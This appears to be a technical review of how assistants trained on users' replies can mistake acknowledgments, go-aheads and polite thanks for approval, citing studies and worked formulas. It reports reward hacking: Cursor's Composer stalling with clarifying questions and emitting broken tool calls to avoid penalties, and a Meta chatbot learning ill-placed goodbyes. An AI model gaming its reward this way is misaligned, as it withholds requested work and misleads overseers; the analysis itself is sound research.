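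The paper's theory gives a more precise prediction. Let $x$ be the conversation, $y$ the assistant's response and $o$ the user's reply. If the model updates its probabilities as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would, then

$$\log \frac{P(y \mid x, o)}{P(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{P(o \mid x, y)}{P(o \mid x)}$$

The training signal for the whole response depends on the ratio of how likely the user's reply is after this response to how likely it is after the model's responses to the same request in general. If users are equally likely to type "ok" after any response, the ratio is 1 and the signal is zero. Pure acknowledgments would then have no effect on training, which is what a developer wants.

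A go-ahead can produce a positive training signal without showing approval. Suppose users type "ok" after 4% of possible responses to a request, but after 20% of those that end with "Shall I continue?" The signal for asking is then $\log 5$, or about 1.6, and training makes the question more likely, however the work turns out. Kleine Buening and colleagues can interpret the signal as the user's satisfaction only by also assuming that users tend to choose replies according to how good they found the response. That assumption doesn't hold for someone who types "ok" because the assistant asked a question. Real language models also aren't ideal Bayesian reasoners, so a model that recognises the "ok" as permission might learn nothing from it.

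The method worked better with informative replies. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 feedback-rich conversations from WildFeedback and on 14,000 random ones from WildChat.

| Test | Before training | Feedback-rich conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |

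The random conversations still helped on two of the three tests, so uninformative replies seem to weaken the training signal more than they distort it. But the method has no protection against insincere or harmful encouragement. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards breaking its rules, and praise like that Liu and colleagues found for jailbroken answers might do so.

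### Corrections that model judges miss

In their 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoid ambiguous praise by discarding all positive feedback. They study whether a complaint helps a model repair its answer, and separate what the complaint says from the fact that it is negative. For one experiment, they had a model insert errors into good answers to difficult questions, for example by removing the condition from a command so that it deleted every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve the answers using different amounts of feedback.

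| Feedback | Larger model fixes the error | Smaller model fixes the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Knowing only that the answer was wrong gave about a third of the benefit of a full correction. A label that records just "negative" therefore loses most of the value of a detailed complaint. Reducing "great" to "positive" loses much less, because the word conveys little else.

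The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. They first removed about half, which reflected only one person's wishes, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. The larger model resolved the complaint in 89% of cases with the user's feedback and 70% without it. The smaller model did so in 53% of cases with the feedback and 26% without it.

These results seem to contradict those of Liu and colleagues, who had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers with and without the user's complaint. A reward model preferred the version that used the complaint only 48% of the time on LMSYS conversations, and 19% when it wasn't given the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the reward model was at fault. They took the cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which answer was better. With real complaints,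 it chose the corrected answer in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

The figures for real complaints are less certain than they look, because another language model judged which answers had fixed the problem, and its decisions agreed poorly with a human check (kappa 0.24). Agreement was much better for the inserted errors (kappa 0.81), where the model chose the corrected answer in 55% and 81% of cases. These rates aren't quite comparable with guessing because the model could also declare a tie, but it is still a poor substitute for the user if it fails to choose the only correct answer in 45% of cases.

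When the larger model judged the smaller model's answers, it was right in 88% of cases where it could fix the error unaided, but only 72% where it had needed feedback. This is a problem for WildReward's quality check, which has a language model judge the answer when the user's reply is unclear. The check may catch an obviously wrong answer, but it is less reliable for mistakes the model wouldn't have noticed itself. If the user also misses the mistake and types "ok", the answer can end up with a positive label.

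## How counting acknowledgments as approval distorts the reward

A feedback reader can mistake many acknowledgments for approval without changing which responses the assistant learns to prefer, as long as the mistakes raise every response's score by the same amount. The mistakes distort what the assistant learns when some responses get more "ok"s than others. An assistant can get more "ok"s by asking a question, splitting up a task or saying goodbye, even though none of these improves its work.

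### When the ranking changes

Suppose a developer labels each approval +1, each complaint −1 and everything else 0. For a given response, let $v$ be the approval rate minus the complaint rate. Let $a$ be the share of users who reply without judging the response, whether with an acknowledgment, a go-ahead or a courtesy. If the feedback reader recognises every real verdict but mistakes a share $e$ of the other replies for approval, the response's average label is

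$$s = v + e\,a$$

A reward model with enough data will learn roughly this average. If $a$ is the same for all responses to a request, the misread replies add the same amount to each score. Reinforcement learning usually compares responses to the same request, so the misread replies don't change which ones it favours, although they make the labels noisier.

A developer who fine-tunes directly on positively labelled responses has less protection. Users probably acknowledge directions more often than jokes, for example, so the training set would contain too many directions even if a response's wording had no effect on how many "ok"s it got.

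The ranking can change when the response influences $a$. In this invented example, a user asks the assistant to shorten a report. One response is the shortened report, which gets 8% approval, 7% complaints and 5% acknowledgments. In the other, the assistant describes what it would cut and asks, "Shall I go ahead?" This response gets 2% approval, 10% complaints and 60% replies such as "ok" and "yes". The table gives the two scores in percentage points.

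| Share of "ok"s and similar replies misread as approval | Shortened report | "Shall I go ahead?" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1 | −8 |
| 10% | +1.5 | −2 |
| 20% | +2 | +4 |
| 100% | +6 | +52 |

The question overtakes the finished report when

$$e > \frac{v_{\text{report}} - v_{\text{question}}}{a_{\text{question}} - a_{\text{report}}} = \frac{1-(-8)}{60-5} = \frac{9}{55} \approx 16\%$$

A reader that misreads 10% of these replies would therefore still rank the responses correctly, while one that misreads 20% would teach the assistant to ask first. Such a low error rate can change the ranking because the responses differ by only 9 points in $v$ but by 55 points in $a$. If they differed by 30 points in $v$, the reader could misread more than half of the replies before the ranking changed, compared with less than 4% if they differed by 2 points. The distortion is therefore most likely to change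 the ranking when responses are similar in quality. Each wrong choice then does little harm, but the assistant may repeat it thousands of times.

Real logs contain less approval than this example. Jin and colleagues classified only 1.25% of users' messages in WildChat as positive feedback. Complaints are much more common. About 31% of the messages were further attempts at an earlier request, which suggests that $v$ depends mostly on how often a response fails. This gives some protection against plainly bad responses, but not against responses that ask a polite question, which few people bother to complain about.

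Discarding neutral replies instead of labelling them 0 doesn't solve the problem. The reward then depends on the share of approvals among the remaining replies. In the example, that share is 53% for the report and 17% for the question if the reader makes no mistakes, but 65% and 86% if it mistakes every "ok" for approval. The question overtakes the report once the reader mistakes about 18% of "ok"s for approval, a threshold hardly higher than when neutral replies are labelled 0.

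A single error rate is also a simplification, because readers misread some kinds of reply more than others. With a separate rate for each kind $k$, the score becomes

$$s = v + \sum_k e_k\,a_k$$

A labeller that sees the assistant's question may exclude nearly every go-ahead but still count every "thank you" as approval, as most published labelling schemes do. Its mistakes would then favour responses that people thank the assistant for, rather than ones that ask for permission.

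### Behaviours that attract friendly replies

Training will favour any behaviour that gains more reward from acknowledgments misread as approval than it loses from users' real judgments. What the assistant learns therefore depends on which replies are misread.

If go-aheads count as approval, an assistant can reliably get positive labels by asking permission for work the user has already requested, because users who want the work done have to say yes. The assistant can also end a complete answer with an offer, such as "Would you like me to turn this into a table?" If the user says yes, the positive label applies to the whole response, including any part the user may not have liked.

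Counting acknowledgments as approval rewards the assistant for splitting up tasks, as with the printer instructions. The average reward per message may rise as well as the total, because a user who has finished one step needs to tell the assistant they are ready for the next.

Counting polite thanks as approval rewards a model for saying goodbye early, because a message such as "Glad I could help, have a lovely weekend!" invites thanks and makes it slightly awkward for the user to bring up another problem.

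All of these behaviours have good uses. An assistant should ask before it deletes files, and a beginner may prefer instructions one step at a time. But people say "yes" to useful and needless questions alike, so the label doesn't train the model to tell them apart. Only complaints and missing approval count against the needless questions.

### How users respond to offers

The example depends heavily on the invented 60%, so it would help to know how often users really reply to an offer with a bare "yes". The closest measurement is in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026). They sampled English WildChat conversations with at least three user messages and used a language model to find proposals, which they define as choices the assistant makes about how it will proceed, excluding advice for the user to follow. After a second model checked these,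 they had 395 proposals from 9,410 assistant turns.

| User's response to the proposal | Share |
|---|---|
| Accepts it explicitly | 7.3% |
| Accepts it for certain situations only | 2.0% |
| Carries on with the proposed activity without saying they agree | 41.3% |
| Changes it | 21.5% |
| Rejects it | 3.5% |
| Neither acknowledges it nor builds on it | 24.3% |

Explicit acceptance is far rarer than in the invented example. The 29 explicit acceptances followed only about 0.3% of all assistant turns, and some of those users presumably wrote more than "yes". If the logs also contain praise at the rate Jin and colleagues found, counting all 29 as approval would increase the positive labels by less than a fifth. However, all the extra labels would fall on the 4% of responses that contain a proposal. Peng and colleagues' 572 mislabelled refusals suggest that a small number of errors can matter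 when they all concern one kind of response.

Positive labels become more common if the reader also treats carrying on as a sign of satisfaction, as some schemes do. Chen and colleagues give an example from a separate, constructed test. An assistant proposes signing the user up for in-person sessions, and the user replies, "Email me the schedule and the address." The user is going along with the plan but hasn't said whether it is a good one. If the reader counted such replies along with the two kinds of stated acceptance, about half of all proposals would get a positive label. That is close to the 60% in the earlier example, but reaching it requires a much broader mistake than misreading "yes".

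WildChat may also understate how often newer assistants make offers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of how people's conversations with ChatGPT changed over time, found that the model suggested a direction in 42.9% of turns and that participants followed 43% of these suggestions. The study evidently defines suggestions more broadly than choices about what the assistant should do next. The share of conversations in which participants followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o. This could be because ChatGPT made more or better suggestions, or because conversations became longer. People can also follow a suggestion by typing a detailed request, so the figures don't measure bare "yes" replies.

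OpenAI has since tried to reduce some of these endings. Its *ChatGPT release notes* for March 16, 2026 announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant with less "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The entry doesn't explain what caused the phrasing. Mistaking users' go-aheads for approval could produce it, but so could paid raters who like answers that end with an offer, or a reward for longer conversations.

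People can also fall into the habit of asking unnecessary closing questions without any training on rewards. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (2017) describes a chat service in which several human workers jointly answered each user. The workers had different ideas about when a conversation was over, so they often asked users the closing question more than once. One user eventually asked, "Why keep asking?" Another wrote "ok good. Thanks for the help!", was asked whether there was anything else, and answered, "Nope. Thanks a lot". A system that counts thanks as approval would give the workers two positive labels for the same help, and the second would reward the unnecessary question.

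Assistants may also ask for confirmation because they have lost track of what the user agreed to. In the constructed tests, Chen and colleagues gave agents long conversation histories and then a task that an earlier agreement might cover. With a DeepSeek model and memory switched on, the rate of redundant confirmation was 68% in one agent program and 89% in another, which was 23 and 6 percentage points lower than with memory off. Poor memory explains some needless questions, so a developer who sees many of them can't conclude that the reward is at fault.

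To test this directly, a developer would train two assistants on the same log, labeling go-aheads as approval for one and setting them aside for the other. The developer would then count how often each assistant asked for permission it already had. None of these studies made that comparison, so counting "yes" replies as approval remains a plausible but unproven cause of confirmation questions and closing offers.

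### A coding model that learned to ask instead of act

Cursor's coding model, Composer, did learn to ask too many questions from a reward based on real use, though for a different reason. The reward depended partly on the edits Composer made to users' code. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had begun to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written.

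Under the formula, this can happen even if the reader makes no mistakes. Suppose a difficult edit would draw 10% approval and 25% complaints, for a score of −15 points. If a question can't lose points, it scores 0, which is higher than the edit's score whether or not the request was unclear. Jackson and colleagues wanted Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but the reward never encouraged it to stop asking and start editing.

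Composer's developers noticed the problem because they were monitoring how often the model edited code. That rate would have fallen steeply if they had done nothing. They changed the reward, and the editing rate stabilised. The reward alone would have been a poor warning, because it rises when the model avoids penalties.

There was a similar gap in how Cursor handled invalid tool calls, such as a badly formed instruction to read a file. Cursor originally discarded these cases from Composer's training data. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded attempts weren't penalized. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

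Leaving out feedback can create the same kind of gap. If a developer drops every turn in which the assistant asks a question, to avoid mistaking a "yes" for approval, they also lose the complaints about needless questions, which are the main evidence that the assistant should have proceeded without asking. It is safer to keep those turns and set aside only the replies that tell the assistant to go ahead.

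### Hearts and early goodbyes at Meta

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account of a model that learned to attract friendly reactions. The researchers trained versions of a Llama 3 model to receive more heart reactions from users of the Meta AI chatbot. Users give a heart by holding down a finger on a message and picking the emoji, and only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one.

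The researchers chose hearts partly because they considered them easy to interpret as positive. They also found that a 10-point increase in the share of messages a new user reacted to with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. These correlations across users don't show that training a model to attract hearts would keep more users, because people who like the chatbot may both give more hearts and stay longer.

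Han and colleagues observed that users often gave a heart to end a conversation on a warm note. Even a heart given sincerely can therefore be poor evidence about the message it is attached to. The last message may receive credit for help that came earlier, or just for a kind farewell.

The training had three steps:

1. The researchers assembled a million messages, with enough hearts for 10% of the examples to have one. Every other message counted as a 0, including those that users had liked without reacting.
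2. They trained a reward model to predict whether a message would receive a heart, given up to ten turns of the preceding conversation.
3. They trained the chatbot with this reward alongside existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when Meta tested those versions. However, it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. The high correlation does not show that hearts measured the quality of an answer.

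Meta then tested the three chatbots on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Measure | Weight on hearts: 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | about 100 | about 110 | about 128 |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The helpfulness and safety figures come from fixed sets of prompts, not from these conversations. The strongest weighting raised the rate of hearts by 28%, with an uncertainty range of about 19% to 37%. The effect is clear but small in absolute terms, at 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

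"Bye" became almost four times as common under the strongest weighting. In the training data, messages containing the word were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?"

Some of the goodbyes were out of place. In one comparison, a user greeted the chatbot, and the heart model preferred the response that said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Under the strongest weighting, the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. In another conversation, after it had already wished the user well, it replied to their "ok" with another "Bye!"

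The goodbyes probably account for little of the 28% increase in hearts. If messages with "bye" kept getting twice the average number of hearts, raising their share by about 2 percentage points would increase hearts by only about 2%. Other farewells, such as "take care", may also have contributed. But the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and users may have liked it. This resembles the flattery problem at OpenAI more than a misread acknowledgment, since the users' pleasure may have been real.

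Han and colleagues report that helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages have no clear meaning because the score has no natural zero. The difference between two scores is more useful. The helpfulness model learned from pairs of answers, so a difference corresponds to how often annotators would prefer one answer to the other. A gap of 0.25 implies that they would choose the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable loss but not a severe one.

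The researchers saw no visible reward hacking, meaning tricks that raise the reward without improving the answer, in the version with a weight of 0.1. They seem to mean that it didn't repeat its goodbyes. But its rate of "bye" almost tripled, and it too asked about half as many questions. They suggest that a future version could reward hearts only for answers that also score well on helpfulness. A goodbye could then earn a reward only when it was fitting.

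Hearts are a different signal from "ok", so this evidence is indirect. They most resemble the polite remarks with which people end a chat. In the formula, $a$ would be the rate at which users send hearts to mark a friendly ending. The assistant's goodbyes raise that rate, and its questions lower it because they keep the conversation going. The reward therefore discouraged questions, whereas a reward that counted go-aheads as approval would encourage them. The same mistake could make an assistant ask too few questions or too many, depending on which replies are counted.

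### Different signals, different side effects

An earlier experiment, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024), compared several signals on the same conversations. It used 3.1 million messages that people sent to BlenderBot, Meta's social chatbot, between August 2022 and January 2023, and an equal number of the bot's replies. The model had about 3 billion parameters and was much weaker than current assistants, so the work is mainly useful for comparing the signals with one another.

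For each signal, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether the user's next message would count as good. BlenderBot wrote 20 candidate responses, and the classifier picked the highest-scoring one. The researchers didn't retrain BlenderBot, so any change in behaviour came from choosing among responses it could already write. Crowdworkers compared the chosen responses with ordinary ones, and a language model checked them for unwanted behaviour.

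| What counted as a good response | Lead over ordinary responses (points) | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary responses, for comparison | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| No user signal: the most probable candidate | +3.0 | 43.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| The user replied at all | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The reply had at least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
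| Positive or neutral reply of at least 5 words | +8.5 | 60.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Positive reply of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The signal that counts both positive and neutral replies as good is the most relevant to acknowledgments. When only positive replies counted, 41% of the chosen responses sought information, such as "tell me about the dune", which was no more than when the researchers ignored user feedback and picked the most probable candidate. When neutral replies counted too, the figure rose to 60%. People often answer questions in a neutral tone, so counting neutral replies as successes rewards the chatbot for asking. Each percentage seems to be based on about 200 responses, but a 19-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

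The extra questions weren't always useful. Responses that both sought information and went off topic rose from 3% to 8% under this signal, compared with 3.5% when only positive replies counted. Crowdworkers still preferred responses selected using this signal to ordinary ones by 8.5 points. Comparing single responses may miss how tiresome ten questions in a row are, because one question can seem friendly.

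None of the tone-based signals counted a bare "ok" as approval. Pang and colleagues required at least five words because their classifiers struggled with very short messages and because they took a short reply as a sign that the user didn't want to engage. In one of their examples, a user answers a question about food with "Okk pizza", which they label as a bad outcome for the chatbot. Treating short replies this way is the opposite mistake from a false accept, and it penalizes responses that people have no reason to discuss further. A short reply to a social chatbot may well mean boredom, but a user who asks an assistant when the backup runs can type "ok" and be perfectly satisfied.

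Under the "replied at all" signal, a bare "ok" counted as a success, and so did every complaint. It was the only signal whose chosen responses did no better than ordinary ones, and it produced the most controversial messages. Pang and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have favoured messages that provoke people into answering. Chance could explain much of the increase in controversy, which was only from 17% to 24.5%, but their explanation is still plausible because an angry reply earned the same label as a pleased one.

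The researchers propose releasing the improved chatbot and collecting new feedback, which could correct an excess of questions once users tire of them. That might work for closing offers, which users can ignore. It would work less well for "Shall I go ahead?", because an annoyed user still has to say "yes" to get the report. In the invented example, when every "ok" counts as approval, the question leads the finished report by 46 points. Even if each new complaint replaced an "ok", complaints about the question would have to rise from 10% to more than 33% before the finished report regained the lead.

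## Checking whether a reply is a verdict before scoring it

A feedback reader can keep acknowledgments and thanks out of the reward by first checking whether a reply judges the result at all, and only then whether the judgment is favorable. Kongsilp compared this kind of reader with two simpler ones by training small assistants on the labels each produced. This comparison is the most direct test so far of whether mistaking courtesy for approval harms an assistant, although all the users were simulated.

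### An assistant that trains every night

Most of the experiments used the smallest version of the open language model Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters, as a shopping assistant in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The assistant received a request, such as men's loafers in a certain size and price range, and had 15 steps to search, browse and click "Buy Now". WebShop scores each attempt from 0 to 1 by how well the purchase fits the request, and Kongsilp counts anything below 0.5 as a failure.

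Every day the assistant attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to the results. A judge then chose which attempts the assistant should learn from. Overnight, a program fine-tuned the assistant to reproduce those attempts, mixing in recent examples from earlier nights. The assistant was also tested regularly on 50 tasks it never practised. Kongsilp completed 127 runs on two benchmarks, most lasting between two weeks and two months and a few lasting a year.

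With WebShop's own score as the judge, the average exam result rose from 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the assistant judged its own attempts, its result rose to 55 in the first week but fell to 27 by day 14. Assistants that never trained scored 14.

The exam mostly measured whether the assistant could finish a purchase. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps in the others. After two weeks of training with the true score as judge, it bought something in 99% of them, but its purchases fitted the requests no better than before. A few bad examples can quickly undo the skill of finishing a purchase. An assistant might gain and lose a subtler skill more slowly.

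### Three feedback readers

The three readers were separate copies of the same small model, and their weights stayed fixed while the assistant trained. Each received the user's request, the user's words and the kind of move the user made next, such as replying or leaving, but not what the assistant had done. Each output 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (one part wrong), 0 (wrong) or "null" (unclear).

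An attempt that scored 100 or 80 became a training example, though an 80 counted half as much. After a 20 or a 0, the assistant could try once more, and the new attempt became an example if the reader thought the user approved of it. A null had no effect.

The readers could also abstain when their confidence was low. Each possible answer began with a different token, so the probability of the first token served as the reader's confidence. If that probability was below a threshold, the answer became null.

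- **The dataset reader** learned from 39,775 real reactions with the satisfaction labels from the WildReward project, plus 5,739 silent or noncommittal replies labelled null. Its threshold was 0.70.
- **The distilled reader** learned to imitate a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which had labelled about 111,000 reactions from public datasets. The larger model also wrote 4,728 difficult ones, including sarcasm and polite unhappiness. The threshold was 0.65.
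- **The two-question reader** first decided whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, for which it needed a confidence of at least 0.80. Only then did it give a score, with a threshold of 0.70. Its training data added 1,778 examples of warm thanks after a failure.

Kongsilp gives the following examples. The dataset reader's column shows the answers it actually gave, but the other two columns mostly show the answers their labelling guides called for, so they make the later readers look more reliable than they were.

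| Reaction | Dataset reader | Distilled reader | Two-question reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perfect, exactly what I needed" | 100 | 100 | Clear verdict, 100 |
| "Ok, that works" | 100 | 80 | Clear verdict, 80 |
| "Great, now can you also…" | 80 or null | 80 | Clear verdict, 80 |
| The next request, with no comment | 80 or null | 80 in the guide, mostly null in use | Not a clear verdict |
| "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" | 100 | Often approval | Not a clear verdict |
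| "I guess that'll do" | 100 | Null | Not a clear verdict |
| "I said size 9" | 20 | 20 | Clear verdict, 20 |

A bare "ok" isn't among the examples, and in "Ok, that works" it is "that works" that expresses the judgment. The readers also couldn't recognise a go-ahead, because they couldn't see whether the assistant had just asked a question. When collecting training data for the distilled reader, Kongsilp skipped turns where the assistant had only asked a question.

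### How polite goodbyes ruined three runs

The dataset reader's test was easy because the simulated user either stayed silent or used one fixed kind of sentence for each outcome, so there were no polite replies to failures that it could misread. Its five runs averaged 40 on day 14, better than self-judging but well below the true-outcome baseline.

For the distilled reader, Kongsilp used a more realistic simulated user. When the assistant bought nothing, this user gave up half the time, repeated the request 30% of the time and otherwise stayed silent. These chances varied with the user's personality, which could be polite or blunt, for example. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the replies.

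Two of the five runs with the distilled reader reached 55 and 57 by day 14. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. That night, each of the three had trained on one to three attempts that ended in a polite goodbye. In one such attempt, the assistant failed to buy the loafers, and the distilled reader gave a score of 100 to the user's parting reply, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!"

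The reader's confidence was 0.92, so a threshold of 0.80 or 0.90 would not have caught the mistake. A confidence threshold catches only low-confidence errors, and this reader had learned to treat warm thanks as approval. The dataset reader misread the same kind of reply with a confidence above 0.9.

Testing hadn't revealed the problem because Kongsilp counted only complaints classified as approval as false accepts. The distilled reader's threshold was the lowest one at which it classified no more than 3% of complaints as approval. "Thanks for trying" isn't a complaint, so a reader could classify every such reply as approval and still meet the limit. For the two-question reader, Kongsilp kept the 3% limit but also counted unclear replies that the reader classified as approval.

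A larger model might not have solved the problem either. Even with the revised guide, Qwen3-32B misclassified as approval about half of the polite complaints and sarcastic remarks it had written itself, along with 16% of the replies offering thanks for trying.

Kongsilp then had both readers label the same 2,622 reactions from the earlier runs. The distilled reader wrongly labelled 93 of 589 goodbyes and polite complaints as approval (15.8%), while the two-question reader did so for only 6 (1.0%). But the two-question reader also correctly labelled fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%.

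The drop to 1.0% is probably close to the best case. Kongsilp built the two-question reader after seeing the failed runs, and its labelling guide includes a goodbye almost identical to the one about the loafers. The test reactions also came from the same simulated user that had exposed the problem. None of the readers was trained on shopping conversations, so the result isn't just memorisation. But the result doesn't show how well the reader would handle forms of politeness its designer hadn't seen.

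Other developers have used parts of the same idea. The prompt in *Conv-to-Bench* (2026) combines the check with the scoring by counting gratitude as positive only if it clearly refers to the usefulness of the previous answer. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to check whether a reply contains a meaningful correction before extracting one. It has no similar check for approval. Instead, the model votes +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority vote is used. Repeated votes can remove random errors, but they wouldn't help if the model consistently misread thanks.

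### One bad example on the first night

With the two-question reader, four of five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the baseline's 63. The fifth fell to 0 after training on a single goodbye on the first night.

One collapse in five is about what an error rate of 1% would produce. If the assistant bought nothing in about 80% of its first 30 tasks, as in the exam before training, the user would have given up about 12 times. The chance of misreading at least one goodbye was then

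$$1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 11\%$$

in each run, and about 45% across five runs. A reader can therefore be 99% accurate on goodbyes and still ruin a run, because an untrained assistant fails so often and has so few good examples to offset a bad one.

Across 97 two-week runs, Kongsilp found that runs with a larger share of failures among their training examples tended to finish with lower exam results. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The relationship is partly circular, because an assistant that has stopped buying can only produce more failures to train on. Excluding the runs that used the true outcome as judge weakened the correlation to −0.61.

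The first night provides better evidence because every run started at about the same level. Of the 20 WebShop runs that used one of the three readers, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one never accepted any example and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or higher. The numbers are small, and the runs differed in their readers and simulated users, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

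### The cost of waiting for a clear verdict

Scores in the four successful runs with the two-question reader fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and to between 9 and 22 by day 60, about the same as for self-judging. The true-outcome baseline was still at 62. Only 2% to 10% of the examples in these four runs were failures, so misread politeness was no longer the main problem.

A shortage of examples may have been the cause. These runs gained about two examples a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the baseline, and trained on only 10% to 13% of their own successful attempts. The simulated user contributed to the shortage because it said nothing or moved on without comment after 40% of perfect purchases, and the reader was designed to abstain in both cases.

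Kongsilp doesn't claim to know why the runs declined. Runs with the dataset reader held their gains for two weeks with at most seven examples in total, which is evidence against a simple shortage of examples as the cause. The baseline also had no second attempts, so the judge wasn't the only difference in its training. Limiting the baseline to two examples a day would show whether scarcity alone causes the decline.

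Another of Kongsilp's judges shows that avoiding mistakes isn't enough. It used a fixed rule that was given the kind of reaction the simulated user had chosen, so it never misread a reaction or accepted a failure. But it found at most seven examples per run in two weeks. Three of its runs finished between 54 and 61, and the other two between 14 and 19, barely better than no training.

How strict a reader should be depends on how often the assistant fails. Using the error rates from the test on recorded reactions, suppose a log has 100 plain acceptances and some number of goodbyes or polite complaints:

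| Goodbyes and polite complaints | Distilled reader: correct and wrong approvals | Share wrong | Two-question reader: correct and wrong approvals | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 and 2 | 2% | 59 and 0 | Under 1% |
| 100 | 70 and 16 | 18% | 59 and 1 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 70 and 158 | 69% | 59 and 10 | 15% |

The distilled reader provides almost a fifth more correct examples with very few extra mistakes when failures are rare, but most of its approvals are wrong when failures are common. A developer could therefore start with a strict reader and make it less strict as the assistant improves, though nobody has tested this on user replies.

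The training method matters too. Fine-tuning on accepted attempts depends heavily on the share of them that are failures. Reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same request depends more on the difference between two rates:

$$J = P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{good}) - P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{bad})$$

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty automatic graders, explains that the training signal is then proportional to $J$. According to the theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a model improves if $J$ is above 0 and gets worse if it is below 0. If plain acceptances are treated as good results, and goodbyes and polite complaints as bad ones, $J$ is 0.54 for the distilled reader and 0.58 for the two-question reader. By this measure the two readers are almost equally useful, although three of five runs collapsed with one reader and only one of five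 did with the other.

Experiments with noisy grading also suggest that this kind of training can tolerate many errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), when the grader wrongly rejected 5% of good answers, raising the false-accept rate from 5% to 50% lowered the best average test score only from 0.892 to 0.878. However, that result comes from a single random seed, and the errors were random. When thanks are misread as approval, the errors fall on particular kinds of response, and an assistant can learn to produce more of those responses, as Meta's chatbot did with its goodbyes.

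A threshold that works for one kind of task may also be too loose for another. Kongsilp retrained the distilled reader nine times, leaving out one type of task each time. The retrained versions misclassified between 0.5% and 8.1% of complaints about the missing type as approval, with the highest rate for booking and ordering. Language can matter too. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) gives an example from Japanese conversations of a pattern that suggests dissatisfaction in English but doesn't necessarily do so in Japanese. A developer should therefore check the error rate separately for each main type of task and language.

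### Politeness among real users

Customers sometimes thank an assistant or support agent and then give a bad rating. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) describes a customer who wrote politely about a refund that wouldn't go through, thanked the agent and then rated the interaction 1 out of 5. The study covers 70,450 support conversations from a fundraising platform, 3,911 of which had a customer rating.

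Potteiger had GPT-5.4 label each conversation twice, once for the customer's tone and once for how satisfied the customer seemed with the interaction overall. The satisfaction estimate correlated with the ratings at 0.47, compared with 0.36 for tone. Its predictions of a low rating were right 51% of the time, while a negative tone correctly predicted one 29% of the time. This supports asking about the outcome instead of the mood, though Potteiger's employer, Dimension Labs, sells this kind of analysis.

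Both methods still missed about 70% of the customers who gave a rating of 3 or less. Many of these customers probably wrote nothing that revealed their dissatisfaction, in which case a better question wouldn't have helped. GPT-5.4 also marked its confidence as low when the text was too thin or mixed to support a particular score, and a developer could use that low confidence as a reason not to assign one.

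Simulated users probably thank an assistant more often than real people do. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in tasks that researchers normally give to simulated users. The people were polite in 15.3% of their messages, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. Short messages made up 29.0% of the people's turns and 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Real logs may therefore contain fewer warm goodbyes and more bare "ok"s than Kongsilp's. The difference may be smaller for Kongsilp's logs, though, because that study used a different model and gave some of the simulated users terse or blunt personalities.

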